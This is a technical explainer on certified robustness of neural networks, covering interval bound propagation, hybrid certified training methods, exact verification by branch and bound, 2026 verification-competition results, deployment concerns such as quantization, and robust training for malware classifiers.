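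After ordinary adversarial training, a network's accuracy under attack is far higher than the accuracy a verifier can prove. For *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used PGD to train a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255 it was 72.41% accurate under AutoAttack, but a verifier with 1,000 seconds per image couldn't certify any of the first ten images. Even so, the network may well be as robust as the attack suggests. Certified training makes proofs easier to find by building a provable bound into the training loss.

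### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the perturbation set. From these it computes a range for every number in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. An affine layer computes z = Wh + b. If its inputs h lie between l and u, the bounds are:

c = (l + u) / 2 and r = (u − l) / 2

lower bound of z = Wc + b − |W|r

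upper bound of z = Wc + b + |W|r

Here c is the centre of the input range, r is half its width, and |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU layer turns the bounds l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

To certify an input, the developer computes a lower bound on each margin, which is the correct class's score minus another class's score. If every bound is positive, no allowed change to the input can alter the network's answer. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

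For a single affine layer, these bounds are exact and match the worst-case margin of the linear classifier worked out earlier. With more layers they can become too loose. Suppose a network with one input has the margin:

m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

1. x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x + 1) does too.
2. x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The margin's lower bound is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, and its upper bound is 0.5 + 2 − 0 = 2.5.

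The true margin never falls below 0.5, but IBP can't certify the input because its lower bound is −0.5. IBP computes this bound as if the two ReLU terms could vary independently, combining ReLU(x + 1) = 0, which requires x = −1, with ReLU(x) = 1, which requires x = 1.

### Turning the bound into a loss

If bᵢ is the lower bound on the margin over wrong class i, the training loss is:

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ))

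The IBP loss is the cross-entropy loss with every margin at its lower bound, so it can't be smaller than the highest loss in the perturbation set. PGD finds a loss that is at most equal to that highest loss. In the two-class example, the highest true loss is 0.47 and the IBP loss is 0.97. Training that lowers the IBP loss also lowers the limit on the loss any attacker can cause within the perturbation set.

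At the start of training, this limit is too loose to be useful. A network's random weights are a mix of positive and negative numbers whose effects largely cancel, but IBP removes the signs, so nothing cancels. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) calculated the effect for a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units and random weights. On average, the exact output range is 5.6% as wide as the IBP range. The gap grows exponentially with depth.

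Training with IBP alone frequently diverges, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Developers therefore start with ordinary training and raise ε gradually from zero, which gives the weights time to adapt while the ranges are still narrow. In *CTBENCH*, this increase takes up about half of the training on CIFAR-10. Many recipes also phase in the IBP loss:

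κ · L(clean image) + (1 − κ) · L_IBP

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as ε rises.

IBP training is fast because it doesn't need an attack. Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained their CIFAR-10 network with IBP at ε = 8/255 in about 3 hours, compared with 18 hours for ten-step PGD with three restarts on the same graphics card.

### Combining bounds with attacks

CROWN-IBP, the method Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced, tightens the bound at the output. It uses IBP for the inner layers, then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU that could be on or off with straight lines above and below it. In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is simply x + 1. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. Therefore:

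m(x) ≥ 0.5 + (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = 0.5 + (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.5

This certifies the input, because the two terms now share the same x and partly cancel.

At larger perturbation limits, CROWN-IBP uses the tighter bound early in training and gradually switches to plain IBP, which is looser. Mao, Müller and colleagues note that training on IBP bounds consistently gives better results than training on tighter ones, and they cite work suggesting that this is because tighter bounds make optimisation harder. Networks also adapt to the bound used in training. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer digit network with IBP at ε = 0.3, IBP failed to certify 10.68% of the test digits, while CROWN, which is usually tighter, failed to certify 65.26%.

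Newer methods combine IBP, which overestimates the worst-case loss, with PGD, which underestimates it. The resulting training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this is safe as long as a verifier checks the finished network with valid bounds.

SABR first runs a PGD attack, then applies IBP to a small box of radius λε containing the altered image and lying inside the perturbation set. In the example, the attack finds x = −1. With λ = 0.1, the box runs from −1 to −0.8 and IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5. With λ = 0.7, the box runs from −1 to 0.4 and the bound is 0.1. For CIFAR-10, *CTBENCH* uses λ = 0.1 at ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at ε = 8/255.

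TAPS splits the network in two. It uses IBP to compute ranges for the first part's outputs, then runs PGD on the second part within those ranges. The ranges include combinations of values that no real input can produce, which makes the estimated loss too high. PGD may miss the worst combination, which makes the estimate too low, so the two errors partly cancel.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

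L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

With the example's losses of 0.47 and 0.97, α = 0.01 gives a combined loss of 0.48 and α = 0.5 gives 0.72. *CTBENCH* uses α = 0.01 at a limit of 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255, so the larger limit again requires much more weight on IBP.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) suspected that the results of earlier comparisons had depended on how carefully each method was tuned. They gave every method the same budget of 300 training runs per task and looked for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy.

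*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proposed AD-CERT, which replaces the PGD loss in MTL-IBP with ARD's adversarial distillation loss. CC-DIST, an earlier method, trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs.

All results in the table are for CNN7, the standard seven-layer network in this field, trained separately for each ε. Where Kaulen and colleagues list two versions of a method, the table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy.

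| Training | Reported by | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
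| TAPS (with SABR's small box at 2/255) | Mao, Balauca and Vechev | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| CC-DIST | Melis and colleagues | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

With a perturbation limit of 2/255, adding attacks to IBP training raised certified accuracy by more than eight points and clean accuracy by about eleven. At 8/255, plain IBP certified as many images as SABR or MTL-IBP, and the newer methods gained only three or four points of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger limits has stalled.

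Their tuning helped the older methods most. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP at 2/255 had reached 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy, nine and four points lower than in the table. Kaulen and colleagues found that the gradual switch from the clean loss to the certified one, which recent work had dropped, was crucial.

The scores are also somewhat inflated because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the trade-offs were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255.

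AD-CERT leads the other methods in the table by about half a point, but Kaulen and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to half a point between runs of the same method. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT beat CC-DIST by 5.4 points in a direct comparison at 2/255. They ran both methods with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST scored 4.8 points below its published result, so most of that lead probably comes from the settings.

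The five-layer CROWN-IBP network from 2019, still listed on RobustBench, has 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy on the test images is known to within 0.4 points. AD-CERT, published seven years later, has 3.6 points higher certified accuracy and nine points higher clean accuracy.

SortNet, a network that isn't built from ReLUs, does better at this limit, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. By design, none of its outputs can change by more than the largest change to an input value, so a large enough lead for one class proves that the prediction is robust. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of SABR and MTL-IBP.

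### The verifier behind the score

Certified accuracy also depends on the strength of the verifier. In *CTBENCH*, the MTL-IBP network for 2/255 reached 64.41% certified accuracy with a verifier that can search exhaustively, but 0.62% with IBP bounds alone. The IBP-trained network reached 55.99% and 54.22%, respectively.

A developer who verifies test images before release can use the slow search, but if the phone itself is to issue certificates, only the IBP-trained network is practical. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most ε, and the phone proves that its answer is constant within ε of the image it receives. The original image lies within that range, so the attack has not changed the answer. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should favour networks that take little computation to verify, although their reason is the cost of the research itself.

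### Why extra size helps less

IBP is loose when effects inside a network cancel, so training on IBP bounds discourages cancellation. Mao, Müller and colleagues showed that for a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if, for each pair of an input and an output, every path between them pushes the output in the same direction. The earlier example doesn't meet this condition, because x raises the margin through one ReLU and lowers it through the other. If a network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, the condition allows the signs of only 19 of the 100 input-output effects to be chosen freely. A network with no negative weights always meets the condition, and some malware detectors can be built this way.

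This effect can be measured by tightness, the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the IBP range. In a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation size of 8/255, PGD training gave a tightness of 0.007 and a clean accuracy of 69.3%, while IBP training gave 0.977 and 42.2%. SABR at 2/255 had a tightness of only 0.182, which helps explain why it keeps so much more clean accuracy.

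Extra weights add little certified accuracy to a network under such strict constraints. Doubling the width of CNN7 at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. At 8/255, it rose 0.8 points with SABR and fell 0.2 with IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, halving the width lowered certified accuracy by about 0.7 points with either method. Halving the width removes roughly three quarters of a convolutional layer's weights, so a developer may be able to shrink a certified network considerably with little loss of certified accuracy.

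Extra layers can reduce the number of images that can be certified. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP and measured the share of training images IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell. Removing layers also reduces the number of images certified, though not by much. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that IBP training left 620 of the 10,000 test digits uncertified with seven layers and 771 with five.

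Networks designed for phones are poorly suited to IBP, which works better with a few wide layers than with the dozens of narrow ones in MobileNetV2. CNN7 has few layers, but its usual CIFAR-10 version has about 17 million weights, nearly all in one fully connected layer, compared with 2.3 million for MobileNetV2. For a certified on-device model, a narrowed CNN7 is probably a better starting point than a MobileNet.

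### What the bounds can express

Whether IBP can certify a network depends on how its weights represent a function as well as on the function itself. The margin in the earlier example can also be written as:

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + 1))

For x between −1 and 1, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so the outer one lies between 0 and 1, and IBP gives a margin between 0.5 and 1.5. The input is now certified, even though the function hasn't changed. This version follows a construction in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). The paper proves that a ReLU network with exact IBP bounds exists for any function of one input that is made of straight segments and either never falls or never rises.

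For other functions, no such rewriting exists. Earlier work proved that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact IBP bounds. Bounds that use sloping lines, like those in CROWN-IBP, can be exact for |x| and for every other convex one-input function made of straight segments.

With two inputs, even these bounds are too loose for a function as simple as max(x, y), which a network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2, and the tightest bound that treats each ReLU separately is 1.5. Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has this problem for some range of inputs.

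This limit applies only to exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network that approximates it and has IBP bounds arbitrarily close to exact. But that network may have to be too large to be useful on a phone. A verifier that considers ReLUs jointly or splits the problem into cases can also get past the limit, as the jump from 0.62% to 64.41% for MTL-IBP shows in practice.

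### A proven figure or a higher tested one

Melis and colleagues tested each adversarially trained teacher and its AD-CERT student on the same CNN7 design.

| Task | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | none of 10 tried |
| | student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | none of 10 tried |
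| | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | none of 10 tried |
| | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

On the digits, the certified network is the better choice. Its clean accuracy is 0.6 points lower, but its proven robust accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's tested robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student loses 20 points of clean accuracy and misclassifies 46% of unaltered images, so an attacker has little need for adversarial examples. In return, the developer is protected if a future attack lowers the teacher's robust accuracy from 41.99% to below the student's certified 35.84%. MobileNetV2 with good adversarial distillation compares even better with the student, at 82.19% clean accuracy and 50.86% robust accuracy under tested attacks. An undiscovered attack would have to remove another 15 points before the certified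 network had the higher robust accuracy.

Past attacks show that a large drop in tested accuracy is possible but unlikely for plain adversarial training. Stronger attacks have lowered the tested accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by less than two points since 2017. The k-winners-take-all network lost far more because masked gradients had hidden its weakness. A developer who has checked carefully for masking can place a fair amount of trust in the tested accuracy.

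The proven figure is more valuable if the weights leak, because a better attack could lower the tested figure after release, while the certificates would remain valid. At 2/255, the student loses 9.5 points of clean accuracy and has a proven robust accuracy of 65.08%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a classifier that is hard to update and whose errors have serious consequences. At 8/255 on photographs, the tested network is almost always the better choice.

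## When can a finished network be verified exactly?

Exact verification determines whether any change in the perturbation set can alter a trained network's answer on one input. Given enough time, the verifier returns either a proof that no such change exists or a counterexample, which is an allowed change that alters the answer. This can take two seconds or too long to be practical, and the number of weights is a poor predictor of the running time.

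### Writing a ReLU as constraints

A ReLU unit receives a weighted sum s and outputs z = max(0, s). Suppose the verifier has already worked out, for instance by interval bound propagation (IBP), that s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. It can then describe the unit exactly with a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ s

z ≤ u · δ

z ≤ s − l · (1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third line forces z to be 0, and the second then requires s to be at most 0, so the unit is off. If δ = 1, the second and fourth lines together give z = s, so the unit is on. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the usual encoding. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves that it is exact whenever l and u are valid bounds. These lines and the weighted sums of every layer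 together describe the whole network. A solver for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, can then look for the allowed input with the lowest margin.

A unit is stable if s keeps the same sign over the whole perturbation set, and unstable otherwise. Stable units need no switch, because the verifier can replace them with z = s or z = 0.

The margin that IBP failed to certify earlier shows the difference this makes:

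m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

1. x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so the first unit is stable and always outputs x + 1.
2. x lies between −1 and 1, so the second unit is unstable. This leaves two cases.
3. If x ≤ 0, the second unit is off and m = 1.5 + x, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5.
4. If x ≥ 0, the second unit is on and m = 0.5 + (x + 1) − x = 1.5.

The exact range is 0.5 to 1.5, so no allowed change alters the answer. IBP had put the lower end at −0.5.

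### Why the cases multiply

Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so n unstable units give up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable (*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, 2018).

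No known method avoids this growth on every network. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. You can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving a large logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of test problems that turn such puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0). Half of the network computes whether the puzzle's conditions hold, and the other half detects inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every puzzle of this type quickly.

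### Branch and bound

Practical verifiers skip most of the cases by trying a bound that is quick to compute before splitting the problem. In the earlier example, max(x, y) is computed as y + ReLU(x − y), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the margin is 1.2 − max(x, y). If the verifier lets the unit's switch take any value from 0 to 1, the upper bound on the maximum is 1.5, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.3.

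One split repairs this. When x ≥ y the margin is 1.2 − x, when x ≤ y it is 1.2 − y, and both are at least 0.2. A branch-and-bound verifier does the same on a large scale:

1. Run an attack such as PGD, and stop if it finds a counterexample.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin, with straight lines in place of each unstable unit. Stop if the bound is positive.
3. Otherwise pick an unstable unit and split the problem into "on" and "off".
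4. Return to step 2 for each half, and drop every half whose bound is positive.

When the verifier drops a half, it eliminates all the cases inside it. If the bound turns positive after ten splits in a network with 100 unstable units, the verifier eliminates 2⁹⁰ cases with one calculation.

The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, works this way and runs on a graphics card. The α part adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to tighten the bound. The β part includes the on/off decisions in the bound calculation. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out impossible combinations of values. For some smaller networks, it uses a mixed-integer solver.

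Anderson and colleagues give the example of the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) its true output z is 0, but the relaxed encoding allows 0.25. Adding the constraint z ≤ 0.5x₂ excludes that value. On networks that classify MNIST digits, constraints of this kind cut the solver's time by orders of magnitude.

### Training for stable units

Xiao and colleagues gave the first clear example of training a network so that an exact verifier could finish checking it. Earlier methods trained networks to suit one particular approximate certificate.

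An exact verifier proved robustness on only 19 of 100 images for a digit network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1, even with an hour for each image. Pushing weights towards zero during training and deleting the smallest ones raised the share to 89%, with a limit of two minutes per image. Also removing units that were almost always on or almost always off raised it to 91.58%.

They then added a penalty for each unit:

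−tanh(1 + l · u)

If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the unit is stable. Bounds of 1 and 3 give a penalty of almost −1, while bounds of −1 and 3 give 0.96. Training therefore moves each unit's range away from zero. The table compares networks trained with and without this penalty, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Task | Clean, without | Clean, with | Proved, without | Proved, with |
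|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.94% | 98.68% | 91.58% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 98.40% | 98.10% | 86.45% | 89.79% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 97.75% | 97.33% | 77.99% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 64.64% | 61.12% | 45.53% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 50.69% | 40.45% | 7.09% | 20.27% |

Verification became 4 to 13 times faster on the digits and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the proved figure nearly tripled, but accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The new network was probably less robust than the old one, though easier to check.

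On digits at ε = 0.3, a larger network did slightly better under PGD (93.25% against 92.05%), but the verifier timed out so often that it proved robustness for only 59.60% of the images tested.

Certified training, such as AD-CERT, has since overtaken these scores.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and most entrants choose one with a 24 GB graphics card. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

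| Networks | Weights | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 100 s | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
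| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. In some of those questions, the attacker could change only one pixel, which presumably leaves most units stable. The vision transformers have about two thousand times fewer weights but were much harder to verify, even at ε = 1/255. The designers of the vision transformer and the two ResNet benchmarks had removed the images that a simple bound could verify, so the share of questions left unsettled would be lower on ordinary test images.

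Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. That result deserves some suspicion because the benchmark contains hardly any known counterexamples that could expose a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

The competition uses few images, but Ladner and colleagues also give full test-set results for the certified networks used in one of its benchmarks. These networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes IBP with attacks, and α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of the 10,000 test images.

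| Task | Network | Clean | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| | wider CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| | wider CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| | wider CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The first CNN7, which has the standard width, has higher clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 than every network in the earlier comparison. Widening it lowered certified accuracy by almost six points. The wider network may well be more robust, though, because if every image on which the verifier timed out were in fact robust, it would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The standard network is still the better choice for a developer who needs a proof.

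The verifier ran for about 183 hours in total on the 658 images that timed out on the first network, without reaching an answer for any of them. Verifying a random sample of 1,000 images would take less time and still estimate certified accuracy to within about three percentage points.

All of this depends on how the developer trained the network. Within the same time limit, verification produced no proofs for the CNN7 trained only with PGD.

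### Malware detectors, keyword spotters and MobileNets

Malware classifiers are the clearest of the three cases. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified networks with at most one hidden layer of 16 units. Sixteen units have at most 65,536 on/off combinations, so a verifier could check every one. The malware networks in VNN-COMP were larger, but they also needed almost no search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs a PGD attack and then computes bounds without splitting, settled 149 of the 150 questions.

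For malware classifiers, the harder task is choosing which input changes a proof should cover. Robinette and colleagues note that a small numerical change to a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a file has a debug section, doesn't correspond to any change in the file. A proof over such changes can be valid without showing whether the classifier resists real attacks.

A keyword spotter listens for a few set words, such as the phrase that wakes a voice assistant. The 2026 competition had no benchmark for one, so its place on the scale is a guess. Many spotters have tens or hundreds of thousands of weights, fewer than the larger malware networks, and exact verification at a small ε is probably practical if training has kept most units stable. But a spotter usually works on a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. A proof about small changes to the spectrogram doesn't directly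 cover small changes to the sound unless the verifier also includes the conversion from sound to spectrogram.

MobileNets are much harder to verify because they have many units, despite their modest weight counts. A convolution reuses the same few weights at every position of the image, but each position has its own unit. On a standard 224-pixel photograph, the first layer of MobileNetV2 applies 32 filters at 112 × 112 positions, which makes about 400,000 units. The whole network has roughly six million. Each unit's output is also capped at 6, so an unstable unit can have three cases instead of two.

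Bounds can now be computed for a network of that size. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Scepter, a tool that prepares the bound calculation in advance for a given network design. Using sloping-line bounds similar to CROWN's, Scepter completed an analysis of ResNet-50, with 2.94 million neurons, and VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any competing tool finished analyzing had about 968,000 neurons.

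A verifier can finish calculating bounds without proving robustness, because the bounds may be too loose. Faster calculation helps when the verifier has to repeat it on many pieces of a problem. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved 68 properties on which the same splitting procedure timed out with an older bounding tool. A useful certified accuracy at the usual ε still looks out of reach for a MobileNet that had only adversarial training.

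### From the verified model to the shipped one

Most verifiers analyze a network in exact real arithmetic, but a phone rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100 million + 1) − 100 million gives 0, while (100 million − 100 million) + 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore change slightly when a compiler reorders a sum, or when the model runs on a different chip or a new version of its software.

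To deal with this, the competition checks every counterexample on one fixed version of the software, running on a CPU instead of a graphics card. If the output crosses the decision boundary only when the judges allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that an input very close to the boundary may still count as a counterexample on one system and not on another.

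A developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly larger margin. If rounding can change the margin by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact margin stays above 0.001 also covers the phone. But someone has to establish that limit for the phone's own software, which a few test runs can't do. PyRAT, one of the competition's tools, accounts for rounding in its own calculations when it runs on a processor, but not for what a phone's compiler does later.

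Converting a network to 8-bit integers changes it much more than floating-point rounding does. The converted model is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it. One remedy is to bound the difference between the two models' class scores. If each class score of the 8-bit model stays within d of the original's over the whole perturbation set, the margin shrinks by at most 2d. For example, if the original margin is at least 0.5 and d is 0.1, the 8-bit model's margin is at least 0.3.

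Bounding the two models separately gives a value for d that is too large to be useful. If the bounds show only that both scores lie between 0 and 10, the gap could be as large as 10, even when the true gap is 0.05. Tools such as ReluDiff and NeuroDiff instead track the difference through the network layer by layer, which works because the two sets of weights are nearly equal. These tools require both models to have the same structure. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) extends the method to pruned networks by putting zeros in place of the removed units.

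*SimCert*, however, proves only that the gap is small for at least a given share of the inputs in a region. This is useful against random noise, but an attacker with the weights will search for inputs in the remaining share, even if it is only 0.1%. A proof against attack therefore has to cover every input in the region.

The alternative is to verify the integer model directly. Rounding restricts each continuous quantity to at most 256 values, and every jump between values can add a case to check. Results at the lowest precision are discouraging. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) contains 45 verification problems, each with a 480-second limit, about traffic-sign networks that restrict weights or internal values to +1 and −1. In a 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them. That left at most nine that could be proved, so the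 networks' own fragility explains most of the missing proofs, but no tool in the competition proved any of the nine.

Counterexamples are easier to carry over. The developer can run the shipped file on the altered input and see whether it fails.

### Proofs that others can check

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its makers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A developer who uses any of these tools still has to trust code that few people have read.

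A proof certificate removes the need for that trust by listing the steps of the proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. For a set of linear constraints that can't all hold, the certificate is a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint, called a Farkas certificate. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction.

The first margin in this section needs only two. To show that the margin can't be zero or less, the proof takes each case in turn:

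- When x ≤ 0, a margin of at most zero would require 1.5 + x ≤ 0, or x ≤ −1.5. The perturbation set requires −x ≤ 1. With multipliers of 1 and 1, the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false.
- When x ≥ 0, the margin is 1.5, and 1.5 ≤ 0 is false as it stands.

The checker needs only multiplication and addition, and it can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier no longer matter. Gokavarapu shows that each certificate needs at most one more constraint than there are variables, which keeps certificates fairly short, but a search that splits the problem a million times still needs about a million certificates. His work consists of theory and small worked examples. VNN-COMP lists mandatory proofs only as a longer-term goal.

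Such a certificate also covers only the network as encoded for the verifier. If the phone runs an 8-bit copy, a separate proof must cover the difference between the two models.

### Inputs the attacker chooses later

A verifier checks one input at a time, and the developer can only give it inputs that already exist. If it proves robustness for all of 10,000 randomly chosen test messages, it is very likely that fewer than 3 in 10,000 similar messages lack robustness. But an attacker doesn't have to choose messages at random. They can write thousands of versions, run the same public verification software on the copied model, and start from a message that it can't prove robust. Only a property that holds for every possible input would rule this out.

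The device could instead certify each input when it arrives, by proving that the classifier gives the same answer for every point within ε of that input. This covers inputs that nobody had seen when the model shipped.

Exact search is far too slow to run on the device for each input. On the collision-warning networks, which have only 13,000 weights, α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds per proof on a data-centre machine. IBP would add the equivalent of about two runs per input, raising the age-estimation model's time on a phone from 14.4 milliseconds to about 43, and the microcontroller network's from 159 milliseconds to nearly half a second. A network trained for IBP would also have lower clean accuracy.

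The app then needs a rule for inputs without a certificate. It could ask for another photograph or send the input to a server that has time for a longer search. Using a server gives up some of the privacy and offline use that led the developer to put the model on the phone. Honest users would often trigger the rule. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified training leaves well over half of the test images without a proof of a correct answer. An attacker could also trigger the rule on purpose by sending inputs that the phone can't certify.

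A certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same answer, not that the answer is right. An attacker who changes the input by more than ε may therefore get a certificate for a wrong answer.

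## How much does robust training protect malware, phishing and spam classifiers?

Adversarial training protects malware classifiers well against the kinds of attack they trained on, but much less against others. In white-box tests on real Windows programs, it cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%, but a similar detector still missed about half of the files that researchers altered in ways it hadn't trained on. Developers can instead prove that a classifier is robust to some kinds of change, but this usually leads to more false alarms or more missed attacks.

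### Changing features and changing files

A malware classifier often reads features that other software calculates from a file, such as which functions a program imports, whereas an image classifier reads the same pixels that the attacker changes. Many of these features are counts or yes-or-no answers, which have no equivalent of moving every pixel by 8/255. The altered file must also still run and do its damage. But people don't look at programs the way they look at photographs, so an attacker can add a lot of harmless content without arousing suspicion.

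Features can also depend on each other. If a detector of botnet traffic (messages between hijacked computers) uses the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes, the third must equal the product of the first two. PGD doesn't enforce such rules. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) checked PGD's altered examples of botnet traffic and Windows malware and found that none satisfied the rules for its domain.

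An attack on the list of features can therefore make a classifier look weaker than it is. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used gradients to change the features of malicious PDFs without limit, which lowered their classifiers' average robust accuracy to 0.62%. When they built real PDFs from the altered features, average robust accuracy was 94.25%, because the changes had often broken the malware.

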